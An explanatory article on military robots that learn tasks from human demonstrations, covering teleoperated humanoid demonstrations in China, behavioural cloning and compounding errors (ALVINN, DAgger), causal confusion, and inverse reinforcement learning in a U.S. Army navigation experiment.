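# Military robots that learn tasks by observation, and the safety questions they raise

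## What learning by observation means for a military robot

A robot that learns by observation learns a task from examples instead of instructions. A person drives the vehicle, guides the arm or does the job in front of a camera, and a training program adjusts the robot's behaviour until it resembles the example. Armed forces and their suppliers now apply this approach to ground vehicles, drones and humanoid robots. Most of their published work concerns moving around and handling objects, and much less concerns the use of force.

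### The basic terms

A small wheeled robot that has to cross a village under cover must keep close to walls and off open ground. This example is hypothetical but close to a real experiment. Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University taught a robot to stay near the edge of a road and also to travel covertly, using buildings as cover, according to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers*.

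Suppose a soldier first drives the robot through the village by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation. At each moment the robot stores its camera's output and the soldier's steering and speed command. One recorded drive is a demonstration, written as a list of pairs (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on, where o is an observation and a is the accompanying action. A video of somebody else crossing the village would also be a demonstration, but it would contain only observations and is harder to learn from.

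Training turns the demonstrations into a policy, a function a = π(o) that maps what the robot senses, o, to what it does next, a. Training adjusts the numbers in this function, called parameters, until the robot's behaviour comes close to the soldier's. The whole procedure is called imitation learning. Nobody writes a rule such as "stay within a metre of the wall". If the soldier hugged the walls on every drive, the robot should hug them too. If the soldier also passed the well on the left every time, the robot may learn to do that, because the recordings don't show which actions served a purpose and which were only habit.

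The Army experiment partly gets around this. In *Robot Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2018) combined learned visual perception with inverse optimal control, a technique that infers the driver's preferences from a few drives and then plans new routes to match them.

### Live copying, frozen learning and learning in the field

Three quite different arrangements could lead a robot to creep along a village wall, and journalists regularly confuse them.

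The robot may be copying a person live. When an operator in a sensor suit crouches, the robot crouches too. Its action a depends on the operator's posture h at that instant, a = g(h), and the village affects that action only through what the operator sees. The conversion g is hard to engineer because a person and a robot differ in weight, limb length and range of movement, and the robot has to keep its balance while it follows. But the robot stops when the operator does, and it need not retain anything about crossing villages.

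A military robot may run a frozen model, a policy that engineers trained on recorded drives and whose parameters stay the same after delivery. No operator needs to supply the movements. The term "frozen" can mislead because the robot's behavior can still vary. In a new village, the policy receives new camera images and can respond to them in ways that nobody saw in testing.

Finally, the robot may keep learning after it enters service. A soldier may record a new demonstration, or software may update the policy from the robot's own runs. This in-field learning changes the robot's parameters, so tests done before delivery were of an earlier version.

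How a robot uses demonstrations affects what investigators examine after an accident. If a robot that copies its operator live drives into a fence, they look at the operator, the radio link and the conversion software. If the robot runs a frozen policy, they look at the training data. If it learns in the field, they also have to establish who taught it last and what that person taught it.

The Army research involves both switching between learned behaviours and learning new ones in the field, which are easy to confuse. R&D World relayed the researchers' point that the most appropriate learned behaviour can be activated while the robot is operating. A fully frozen model could do this, because the robot is only switching between finished behaviours. Maggie Wigness, one of the researchers, made a larger claim in the U.S. Army release, where she called the technique ideal for "on-the-fly learning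 in the field when mission requirements change". There is some evidence for this, as Wigness and colleagues reported teaching the robot an additional behaviour in the field with minimal demonstration. Trade coverage added to the confusion when Microwaves & RF headlined its account of the same project *Robots are Learning without Human Help*, although people supplied the demonstrations.

Live copying can also produce training data. An engineer who records a session has a demonstration, and enough demonstrations can train a policy, so a robot that is teleoperated today may be collecting data for a self-directed one later. A video of a robot copying someone doesn't show whether a given programme is doing this.

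### The Norinco humanoid

In early December 2026, days before the Zhuhai air show, the military channel of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV aired footage of an armour-clad humanoid robot made by Norinco, a state-owned defence company. The robot crawled, placed a dummy demolition charge and, on one knee, waved four-legged "robot wolves" forward, as The Korea Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show* (2026) reported. Prototypes exist for engineering, reconnaissance and chemical defence roles.

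Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration* describes a separate scene in which a reporter put on a wearable control device, and the humanoid beside her then extended its left arm, squatted, stood up and walked forward as she did. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) adds that this was a different humanoid from the one that crawled.

That is a nearly pure case of live copying, since the reporter supplied the movements and the robot reproduced them. She was franker than much of the coverage that followed, saying that the humanoid "brain" had "not yet fully broken through" and that for now people could copy human experience to the front line.

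The crawl is harder to classify because it could have been produced by a hidden operator, a fixed sequence of movements, or a policy trained on recordings of people crawling. 盛's account of the CCTV report for the Hong Kong site HK01, *中國人形機械兵首亮相珠海航展 能匍匐放炸藥 可與機械狼配合*, presents the control suit as another way to achieve the moves seen on the training ground. This suggests that the crawl was controlled by some other method, which the article doesn't identify. *Повзає та повторює рухи людини*, from the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24, points out that the robot's wave to the wolves is no evidence that it assessed the situation and decided on the group's advance. Global Times attributes the coordination to a communications node on the robot, so the wave may have been mainly for the camera.

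Norinco claims more than the footage shows. Its air-show spokesman, Wang Xiaosen, said that optical and radar sensors let the robot navigate and patrol autonomously. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told Global Times that, judging from the video, the robot still needed human control to avoid obstacles. Both could be right, since the video may not have shown the capability Wang described. Still, a robot that cannot get past obstacles unaided could do little patrolling on its own, and La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the autonomy claim has not been independently verified. Even a verified patrol would not show that the robot learns by observation, because a robot can follow a mapped route using hand-written rules, without any demonstrations.

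Norinco had made similar claims in August 2026, when it announced a full-size humanoid called Fuxi for sentry duty, reconnaissance and patrol, along with a teleoperation system for humanoids of around 90 kilograms (People's Daily Online, *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot*, 2026). The company emphasized sensing human motion and remapping an operator's movements in real time, which is the conversion step of live copying. Global Times did not call the December machine Fuxi, and the two may be different robots.

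An earlier Chinese demonstration caused the same confusion. In November 2025, at an army engineering university in Nanjing, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) showed visitors from 13 countries a robot that copied the fighting moves of a person wearing a motion sensor. Bela's *PLA unveils motion-controlled fight robot to 13 foreign militaries*, in the South China Morning Post, described the copying accurately but then placed the robot in China's drive for autonomous combat systems. NextGen Defense opened its story by asking whether robots had moved beyond simply following code, although this one was following a person's movements. *Chiny zrobiły swojego Terminatora. Pierwszy taki żołnierz-robot zadaje arcyważne pytanie* (2025), in the Polish magazine CHIP, was more careful and put the system closer to advanced remote control than to an autonomous soldier. According to CHIP, artificial intelligence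 helps to stabilise the machine while it repeats the operator's movements.

### Learning, autonomy and the choice of targets

That last detail shows why learning and autonomy need separate words. Learning concerns where a behaviour came from, while autonomy concerns who or what controls it as it happens. A landmine learns nothing, yet once a soldier has armed it, nobody decides when it explodes. The Nanjing robot, by contrast, may rely on learned software for every step it takes while a person still chooses each step.

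The same separation holds for weapons in general. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments are still arguing over the legal form of this definition. Anews notes in a report on those talks that not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence, and that a remotely operated drone may leave targeting entirely to its operator.

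Learning to move or handle things is also different from learning to pick targets. The policy in the village example outputs steering and speed. Its training data contain no targets, so it has no output that means "attack this". Learned target selection would need other data, such as labelled images of vehicles or people, and the law on distinguishing civilians from combatants would become relevant. The demolition charge in the Norinco footage is an example of handling. A robot could learn from demonstrations to set a charge firmly against a wall without learning how to choose the wall or tell who is behind it.

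Published descriptions of some systems leave unclear how much the robot decides for itself. The smallest of the robot wolves is built to carry explosives for what Global Times calls "suicide attacks and tracking strikes", but the newspaper did not report who or what selects the target it tracks. *From dance floor to war*, a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express, drew on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other records. They included a 2025 study by military researchers in which six robots help troops clear a building room by room, using equipment the researchers projected to be five to ten years away. The study did not specify the robots' weapons, their rules of engagement or how they would treat civilians. Reuters found no evidence that China had put an armed humanoid into an operational unit.

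### Why armed forces want robots that learn this way

The oldest argument for military robots is that they can go where commanders would rather not send people. This is a reason to use robots, including the humanoids for which the U.S. Army has opened a competition, but it does not by itself explain why they would be taught by example.

Demonstrations are useful for teaching robots tasks that are easy to do but hard to write down. A soldier can drive a robot across a village under cover at the first attempt, but writing down the rules would quickly produce a long list. The robot should stay near walls, except where the wall faces the enemy, except at dusk, and except where rubble would trap a wheel. A programmer would have to foresee each exception, while a demonstration can convey many of these judgements without spelling them out.

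There is also a shortage of people who could program the robots. Wigness and colleagues designed their method to need minimal human supervision during training, for situations where personnel and equipment are limited. They were writing about disaster recovery, but a unit near the front has the same problem, probably worse. It has plenty of drivers and few or no robotics engineers. A related Army method called APPLD makes use of those drivers. In the U.S. Army's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans*, the researcher Garrett Warnell said that soldiers at existing training facilities could improve autonomous systems "simply by operating their vehicles as normal". APPLD uses the demonstrations to tune a conventional navigation system without replacing it, which is more cautious than training a policy from scratch.

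Missions also change faster than software is released. A robot that learned on Monday to keep to the road's edge may need to keep off the road by Thursday. If the unit can teach it to do so with a few new drives, the unit doesn't have to wait for a contractor to update the software. This is the strongest military reason for learning in the field, but it also causes the most trouble for testing, because no test centre has examined the new behaviour.

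### Why war is a harder setting than a factory or a road

Factories and roads suit learning robots because people have made them regular. Parts arrive in known places, and lanes have markings. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Boston Dynamics trains its Atlas humanoid on production tasks, such as sorting parts, at a Hyundai plant in Georgia. Next week's parts there will look much like this week's. A shelled village has no such regularity, so a wall that gave cover in the demonstration may be rubble by the time the robot arrives.

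Data are scarcer too. Car makers can record driving on ordinary roads every day, but recordings of robots crossing defended villages hardly exist, and training grounds can only approximate those conditions. The Indian Express describes a procurement document from June 2026 in which the PLA set aside roughly $300,000 for equipment to gather and annotate humanoid-robot data, including camera images, radar readings, and records of the robots' movement and of which ground they could cross. The budget is evidence of the PLA's intent, but Reuters still found the robots unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

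Unlike a car in traffic, a military robot also faces an opponent who studies it in order to defeat it. CHIP raised transmission delay and electronic interference as open questions for the Nanjing robot. Both are most serious for live copying, because a robot that takes its movements from a distant operator has nothing to act on when the link fails. A robot running a policy stored on board can keep working through jamming, but an enemy who watches a few crossings can learn that it always keeps to the same side of the street and put mines there.

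## Copying recorded actions and how small errors build up

The most direct way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Engineers were working towards it on a military-funded van in the 1980s, and it is still the most common way to learn from recordings. But if the robot strays a little from the demonstrated path, it sees things the demonstrator never saw, and may respond by straying further.

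### ALVINN

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van. Most of the funding was military. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) credited the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). A U.S. Army laboratory monitored one of the DARPA contracts, which was titled "Road Following".

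The network was tiny by current standards. Its inputs were a 30-by-32 grid of camera pixels and a coarser grid of laser range readings. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing a different sharpness of turn. The van made the turn whose output unit was most active.

Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a human driver's example. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The system then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Training took half an hour, whereas his colleagues had spent many months programming a conventional vision system that performed similarly.

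Pomerleau first trained the network on artificial images, but *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that these worked poorly when the real road differed from them, for instance by curving more sharply. He therefore had a person drive the van at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the live camera picture and the driver's steering, which took about five minutes. Separately trained networks then drove the van on a dirt road, a cycle path and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time and at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

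### From recording to policy

Cloning starts with the recorded pairs of observation o and action a. A robot that reads its sensors 50 times a second collects 3,000 pairs a minute, but neighbouring pairs are nearly identical, so a minute of driving contains much less information than 3,000 independent pairs would.

The engineer then chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the policy's prediction is from the recorded action. For steering, it can be the absolute difference |π(o) − a|, so a policy that turns the wheels 3 degrees where the driver turned them 5 has a loss of 2. If the policy gives a probability to each possible action, the usual choice is the log loss, −log π(a | o). This is close to zero when the policy gives the recorded action a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

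The form of a policy's output can determine whether it avoids an obstacle. If half the drivers passed a boulder on the left and half on the right, a policy with a single steering output, trained to minimise the squared difference from their steering, will learn the average and head for the boulder. With separate outputs for left and right, the policy can give each a probability of one half and then pick one.

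Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. The program runs a recorded image through the network, compares the output with the driver's action, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the difference, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that difference. The first ALVINN needed 30 to 40 passes through its 1,200 images.

Once the policy is driving, its own steering determines the next camera image, whereas during training that image came from the recording whatever the policy predicted. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that researchers usually treated imitation as ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples. That assumption does not hold when the policy is driving.

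### How errors compound

Pomerleau had already noticed the difficulty in 1989. He wrote that a network needs examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. Good drivers rarely demonstrate such recoveries because they seldom leave the middle.

He used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each camera picture seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and changed the recorded steering so that it would bring the van back. This works on a road because simple geometry gives the correction. It is much harder to calculate what an arm should do after a demolition charge starts to slip from its grip.

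Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad the problem can get. Their result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated it, concerns a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. If J stands for the expected total cost, π for the policy and π* for the expert, then

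J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, so the probability of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε. The other arises because the robot may then be in a situation no demonstration covered and get every remaining step wrong. Some tasks produce errors this large, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

Suppose the village robot from the previous section crosses in T = 100 steps and errs on one step in a hundred, so ε = 0.01. If it can never get back on course after an error, the probability that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these probabilities for all 100 steps shows that the robot spends an average of about 37 steps off course. If it recovers at once after each error, the average is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

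The gap widens on longer journeys. Over 200 steps the first robot spends about 114 steps off course and the second spends 2. (The bound T²ε is higher than these averages, at 100 for the shorter journey, because it allows for the worst case.)

Most real robots fall between the two. One that needs five steps to get back on course would spend a little under five of its 100 steps off it. Ross and colleagues express this with a number u, the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound then becomes

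J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

On open ground u is small, since a good driver soon corrects a wrong turn, but beside a ravine it can be close to T. The linear bound also requires ε to be the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. Cloning only makes the error small in the situations the expert reached.

Ross and colleagues demonstrated the consequence in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a policy cloned from a person's steering kept falling off a track floating in space. More laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get free.

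In both games, the policy's own actions led it into unfamiliar situations. The environment can also create them. *Hybrid Imitative Planning with Geometric and Predictive Costs in Off-road Environments* (Dashora, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned planner that, in simulation, struggled with obstacles unlike those in its training data. Both problems are forms of distribution shift, but more practice at recovering from one's own errors only addresses the first.

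### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The engineer first trains a policy by ordinary cloning, then lets it drive and records the situations it gets into, including the bad ones. For each situation, the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken. The engineer adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert may take the controls part of the time so that the robot doesn't collect hours of useless data after leaving the road.

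This restores linear growth because, after a few rounds, the training data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce and the expert's way of recovering from them, which makes ε small in those situations. Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has a total cost at most about uTε above the expert's. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the data from all the rounds. If the network is too simple to imitate the expert across all those situations, ε stays large. If one wrong action is fatal, u is large, and more labelling does not reduce it.

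After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track in the kart game. The Office of Naval Research also paid for part of this work.

DAgger requires more of a human expert than cloning does. The expert has to be available for repeated rounds of training and say what the right action would have been while something else was driving. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) explain that this is difficult off-road because a driver on loose ground depends on instant feedback from the car. Someone who labels single frames afterwards cannot feel the wheels slipping and may choose actions they would never have chosen at the wheel. People also give inconsistent labels. Pan and colleagues conclude that DAgger with human demonstrators can do as badly as cloning.

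Someone must also let the half-trained vehicle make mistakes, which is harmless in a video game but dangerous with a vehicle weighing several tonnes. Training a vehicle that heavy requires a large empty field and a reliable stop button.

### A test on a dirt track

Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a real one-fifth-scale car, weighing 22 kilograms, at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The track was a dirt oval about 30 metres long and 3 metres wide, and its surface changed from run to run. The car had to drive for one minute at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second, equivalent to 135 kilometres per hour for a full-size car. At 50 commands a second for one minute, T was 3,000.

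The researchers avoided the problem of the human expert by using an algorithm instead. It replanned the car's path at every step using a satellite receiver and motion sensors that together cost more than $6,000. The learner, a neural network with about ten million parameters, had only a camera and wheel-speed sensors, which cost less than $500. For cloning, the algorithm drove and the network copied it. For DAgger, control switched at random between the algorithm and the network. The algorithm's share of control fell from 60% to 36% to 21% over three rounds, but it supplied the correct action throughout.

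Each figure below is the average of three test runs. "Completed" means the share of the minute that the car drove before crashing. The expert completed every run, averaging 6.05 metres per second.

| Training samples | Cloning: completed | Cloning: average speed | DAgger: completed | DAgger: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 m/s | – | – |
| 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 6.02 m/s |
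| 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 m/s | 100% | 5.89 m/s |
| 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 m/s | 100% | 6.07 m/s |

With equal amounts of data, the cloned car crashed and the DAgger car did not. One cloned policy hit the boundary on a part of the track that the expert's demonstrations rarely covered, as the theory predicts. The first row is only an apparent exception, because that policy had learned the throttle poorly and drove about a fifth slower than the expert, which gave it more time to correct its steering.

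The experiment was small, with only three runs per policy on a single oval. The expert DAgger learned from was also tireless and consistent, so the results are better evidence that the method works than that soldiers could use it.

### When cloning does better than the old bound

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the T² bound, for years the standard argument against cloning for long tasks, is a weaker argument than had been thought.

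They asked how many demonstrated runs, n, a policy needs in order to come close to the expert. The older analysis implies that n must grow with T². Foster and colleagues proved that, for cloning with the log loss and with probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

R is the largest total penalty a run can incur, and |Π| is the number of policies the training program chooses from. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, R is at most T, the number of steps in the run, and the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to T.

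The proof works by counting whole runs instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. A run without a disagreement adds no cost, and a run with one adds at most R, so the average extra cost per run is at most Rρ. The value of ρ is the same whether the policy or the expert is driving, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. For the village robot that never recovers, ρ is about 0.63, which gives a ceiling of about 63 steps off course. This is lower than the old ceiling of 100 and above the true average of 37.

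The theorem changes the estimate of how much demonstration it takes to lower that robot's error rate. With an error rate of 1%, the robot still spends 37 steps off course, so it is no safer than before.

The guarantee also requires that the network can represent what the expert does and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. Using a separate policy for each step brings back the T² growth. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², though it grows more slowly if the variation has little effect on the outcome.

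Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks did not make cloning worse. Their demonstrators were trained policies, which a network can represent more easily than human behavior. Soldiers driving a vehicle are likely to break the last condition, since no two of them will take quite the same line past a wall. Pan's car may have broken the first, because its expert acted on satellite positions that the learner could not see. Foster and colleagues expect interactive methods such as DAgger to have practical benefits that the theory is still too coarse to explain. Until tests on the actual vehicle show otherwise, anyone planning a military system would be wise to assume that errors compound.

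### Learning from failures as well as successes

DAgger gets examples of trouble by asking the expert what the robot should do in those situations. The robot's own crashes, which are usually discarded, are an easier source of examples, but a robot that copies the actions recorded in a crash learns to crash.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, avoid this problem by using successes and failures for different purposes. Their training program learns a value estimate, a forecast of the total future reward after a given action in a given situation. The reward function adds reward for progress and for reaching the goal, and subtracts it for a collision. The program learns this forecast from both successful and failed runs, so actions that led to crashes receive low values. The policy copies only actions from successful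 runs, and gives more weight to those with higher forecasts.

The researchers trained on 200,000 samples from a simulated wheeled robot, 90% of them from successful runs. They tested in three simulated rooms, with 50 journeys per room, and repeated the test three times. The robot collided on 13.11% of journeys when trained by ordinary cloning of the successful runs, and on 10.89% when trained with the new method. Mixing in the crashes without treating them differently from the successes raised the rate to 14.80%.

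The improvement is modest, and not all of it comes from training on crashes. The same value-based training on successes alone brought the rate down to 12.33%. Results also varied enough between repeated trials that the ranges for cloning and the new method overlapped. In the hardest room, the best policy still hit something on a quarter of its journeys. In trials on a real wheeled robot and a four-legged one, only the new method got through the obstacle courses without colliding or getting stuck, but Wang and colleagues report individual trajectories, not rates. Their "demonstrations" came from a policy trained earlier, so the results don't show how well the method would work with recordings of people.

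### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

The methods described so far need many recordings of each task. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics*, reports that earlier multi-task systems for robot arms used an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. The paper's own method needs as few as one because it largely abandons cloning.

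One method divides each task into two steps, in which the robot moves its hand into place beside an object and then acts on it. The robot keeps every demonstration in memory. Given an instruction in words and an image from a depth camera, it retrieves the demonstration that best matches the instruction and the object's shape. It estimates how the object's position and orientation differ from those in the demonstration, moves its hand to the corresponding position, and replays the recorded hand movement.

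Because the replay does not use camera input, a small error that puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation cannot trigger an even more unusual action. But the robot also does not correct the error, so if the object slips halfway through, the hand still finishes its movement.

Dreczkowski and colleagues compared this method with a single cloned network and with mixtures of the two in 3,450 trials on a real robot arm. With three demonstrations per task, the method did better than any of the alternatives did with 50. They then taught the arm 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each, using less than 24 hours of a demonstrator's time, and ran another 2,200 trials to find where the method fails.

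Each particular movement on a particular object counts as a separate "task", so unzipping two different handbags is two tasks. The arm worked over an area of 80 by 45 centimetres, and each task involved a single interaction. The method's advantage shrinks with more demonstrations. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect that with enough data the single cloned network would overtake their method, because the network does not have to fit every task into the same two phases.

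For military use, the method is more relevant to handling objects than to driving. A robot might learn to turn a particular valve from one demonstration, but it could not cross a village by replaying steering commands without sensing its surroundings.

### Causal confusion

Cloning can also fail when the demonstrations are plentiful and the policy predicts them almost perfectly. One such failure is causal confusion, in which the policy responds to a cue that accompanied the right action in the recordings but did not cause it. This is a separate problem from ambiguity about the demonstrator's goal, because it can happen even when the goal is known.

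Suppose the village robot's inputs include its own previous steering command. At 50 readings a second, the driver's command at any instant is almost always the same as the one before. A policy that just repeats its last command will therefore have a very low loss, both on the training recordings and on those the engineer kept back for checking. On its own, the robot would never begin a turn, so it would drive straight into the first wall.

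Pomerleau guarded against a similar shortcut in the first ALVINN. Besides steering, the network had to output whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and it received its previous answer as an input. That answer seldom changed from one image to the next, so the network could have learned to copy its previous brightness answer without using the image. To prevent this, Pomerleau set that input to random values early in training, until the network had learned to use the image.

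The dirt-track car may be another example. Pan and colleagues found that the edges of the track and parts of a building most strongly activated their network. They took this as a sign that the network had picked out useful features, and a building is a dependable landmark on a single oval track. But a car that steers partly by a building could go wrong if something hid the building, a possibility they did not test.

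More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because the cue and the action still appear together. The engineer needs examples in which one appears without the other. Pomerleau created them artificially with random values. DAgger can also produce them, since a policy that repeats its last command soon reaches situations where the expert would give a different one. On a battlefield, the enemy may create such situations before the engineer does, by moving or faking the cue the policy has learned to follow.

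## Inferring the goal behind a demonstration

Behavioural cloning trains a robot to copy what a soldier did in recorded drives. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer what the soldier was trying to achieve, and the robot then plans its own way of achieving it. For example, a soldier may keep close to a wall on the training ground to stay hidden. A robot that has inferred this aim can still pursue it in a street where the walls are in different places.

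In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a numerical score for how good each situation is for the task, and a program searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by starting from the behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it.

### From paths to weights

The program first divides the ground into small cells and describes each cell with numbers called features. One feature may be 1 for road and 0 for anything else, another may do the same for grass, and a third may be higher for cells closer to a building. Adding up each feature along a path gives the path's feature counts, f.

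The reward of a path is θ·f, where θ is the list of feature weights and f is the list of feature counts. Each count is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added. Suppose a short cut crosses 40 cells of road and 5 of grass, while a detour crosses 50 cells of road. With weights of −1 for road and −3 for grass, the short cut scores −55 and the detour −50. With a grass weight of −2, they would tie. A soldier who deliberately takes the detour therefore reveals that the penalty for a cell of grass is more than twice the penalty for a cell of road.

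People do not always take the best path, so the program needs a rule that allows for lapses. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one that later navigation work has often used. In its simplest form, for a vehicle that always goes where its driver steers it, the probability of a path is

P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all the paths the driver could have taken. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. With the grass weight at −3, the detour is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the short cut. "Maximum entropy" means that, among all the distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrated feature counts on average, this one adds no further preference for any path.

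The program searches for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. It starts with guessed weights, calculates the average feature counts they would produce, and compares those counts with the soldier's. If the soldier's paths contain 12 cells of road edge and the current weights produce 7, the program raises the weight on road edge. Training ends when the two sets of counts match.

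The number of possible paths grows exponentially with length, so listing them all would take too long. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination to find the probability of each move from each cell, then forwards from the start to find how often the driver would visit each cell. On new terrain, the robot labels the cells it sees, applies the learned weights and plans the path with the highest total reward.

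The formula assumes that the soldier is pursuing a fixed weighted sum of the listed features, compares whole paths and not just the next turn, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Random lapses do little harm, but the program can't distinguish a consistent habit from a preference. If the controls pull to the left and the soldier never corrects for it, the program will infer that the soldier prefers to go left.

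Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Given the start and end of a trip, the method predicted a route that shared, on average, 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The best competing inverse method reached 77.7%, so the improvement was small.

### The Army's covert robot

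An army unit will not have 100,000 miles of recordings. In a longer account of their 2018 experiment, Wigness and colleagues explain that they chose the maximum-entropy method because it can learn from a few drives, even imperfect ones.

Their robot was a Clearpath Husky, a small wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner, cameras and a satellite receiver. The scanner mapped obstacles, and an image classifier labelled the ground as road or grass. The researchers also blurred each map, so that a cell's value showed how close it was to an obstacle, to road or to grass. Without the blurred maps, the robot could have learned to prefer road over grass, but not to stay along the edge between them.

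To teach the first behaviour, a person drove the Husky six times along the edge of a road at a paved junction in grassy woodland. The researchers tested the learned behaviour there about two months later, over roughly twice the distance, and then at nine sites in a training facility that resembled a village in the developing world, with gravel and dirt roads. For the second behaviour, covert movement, they recorded four new drives close to buildings and away from open areas, retrained the robot and tested it, all within the last few hours of their field experiments.

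At each site, a person first drove the desired route. The researchers measured the average distance between that route and the robot's path, and did the same for a conventional planner that avoided obstacles but ignored whether the ground was road or grass. They usually ran four trials per site, but only one or two at three of the village sites.

| Behaviour | Demonstrations | Test | Learned planner: mean distance from human route | Conventional planner: mean distance |
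|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge | 6 | Original junction | 3.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Road edge | 6 | Nine village sites | 1.1–4.2 m | 1.5–5.9 m |
| Covert movement | 4 | One village site | 1.4 m | 5.2 m |
| Road edge, avoiding danger zones | 12 | Three village sites | 0.8–1.7 m | 1.0–1.7 m |

In the first village tests, the learned planner came closer to the human route at eight of the nine sites. At the other site, the road was narrower and had less grass beside it, and the Husky left the road in at least one run. The researchers suspect that the cue the planner had learned to follow was missing there.

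The covert result is the most striking because the two planners had differed by less than 0.4 metres on the same ground when the task was to follow the road's edge. The retraining was also fast, which counts against the warning in *Improving Autonomous Robotic Navigation Using Imitation Learning* that inverse methods such as this one may require extensive training. However, the result comes from a single site, and the conventional planner could hardly have done well because it had no information about the behaviour.

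The experiment also measured how close the robot's route was to a human's, not how well the robot was hidden. The features the covert robot used were obstacles, road and grass, and none of them represented an observer or a line of sight. It had learned to stay near buildings and off the road, which hides a robot from some directions but not from a lookout at the end of a building's wall. In the U.S. Army release, Wigness said the method could later use intelligence about areas that adversaries can probably see.

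The researchers took a step in that direction with the danger zones in the table's last row, which were circles two to three metres in radius representing possible explosive devices. The robot received their positions in advance and learned to drive around them while otherwise keeping to the road's edge. At one site, however, the learned and conventional planners had almost the same average distance from the human route (1.68 and 1.70 metres), even though the conventional planner took the robot extremely close to two danger zones in one run. Sometimes the Husky and the human driver went around opposite sides of a zone, which counted as an error. The measure therefore does not reliably show whether a robot avoided the danger zones.

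Wigness and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Satellite positioning was sometimes off by two or three metres near buildings. They corrected for this by aligning each path with a surveyed starting point, but this can't remove an error that changes along the way. In the danger-zone tests they used surveying equipment instead. A person drove the Husky at the start of each trial, which also filled in its map, so it had the general layout before it planned a route. In a real operation that information would have to come from another source, and the researchers suggest a drone.

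The robot's viewpoint was also low. According to the Army release, all the tests so far had used the Husky, and larger vehicles would see the ground from a different height and manoeuvre differently. John Rogers, another of the researchers, nevertheless suggested in the release that the approach could help the Army's Next Generation Combat Vehicle learn to handle unforeseen conditions. The experiment provides no direct evidence for that, or for anything beyond navigation.

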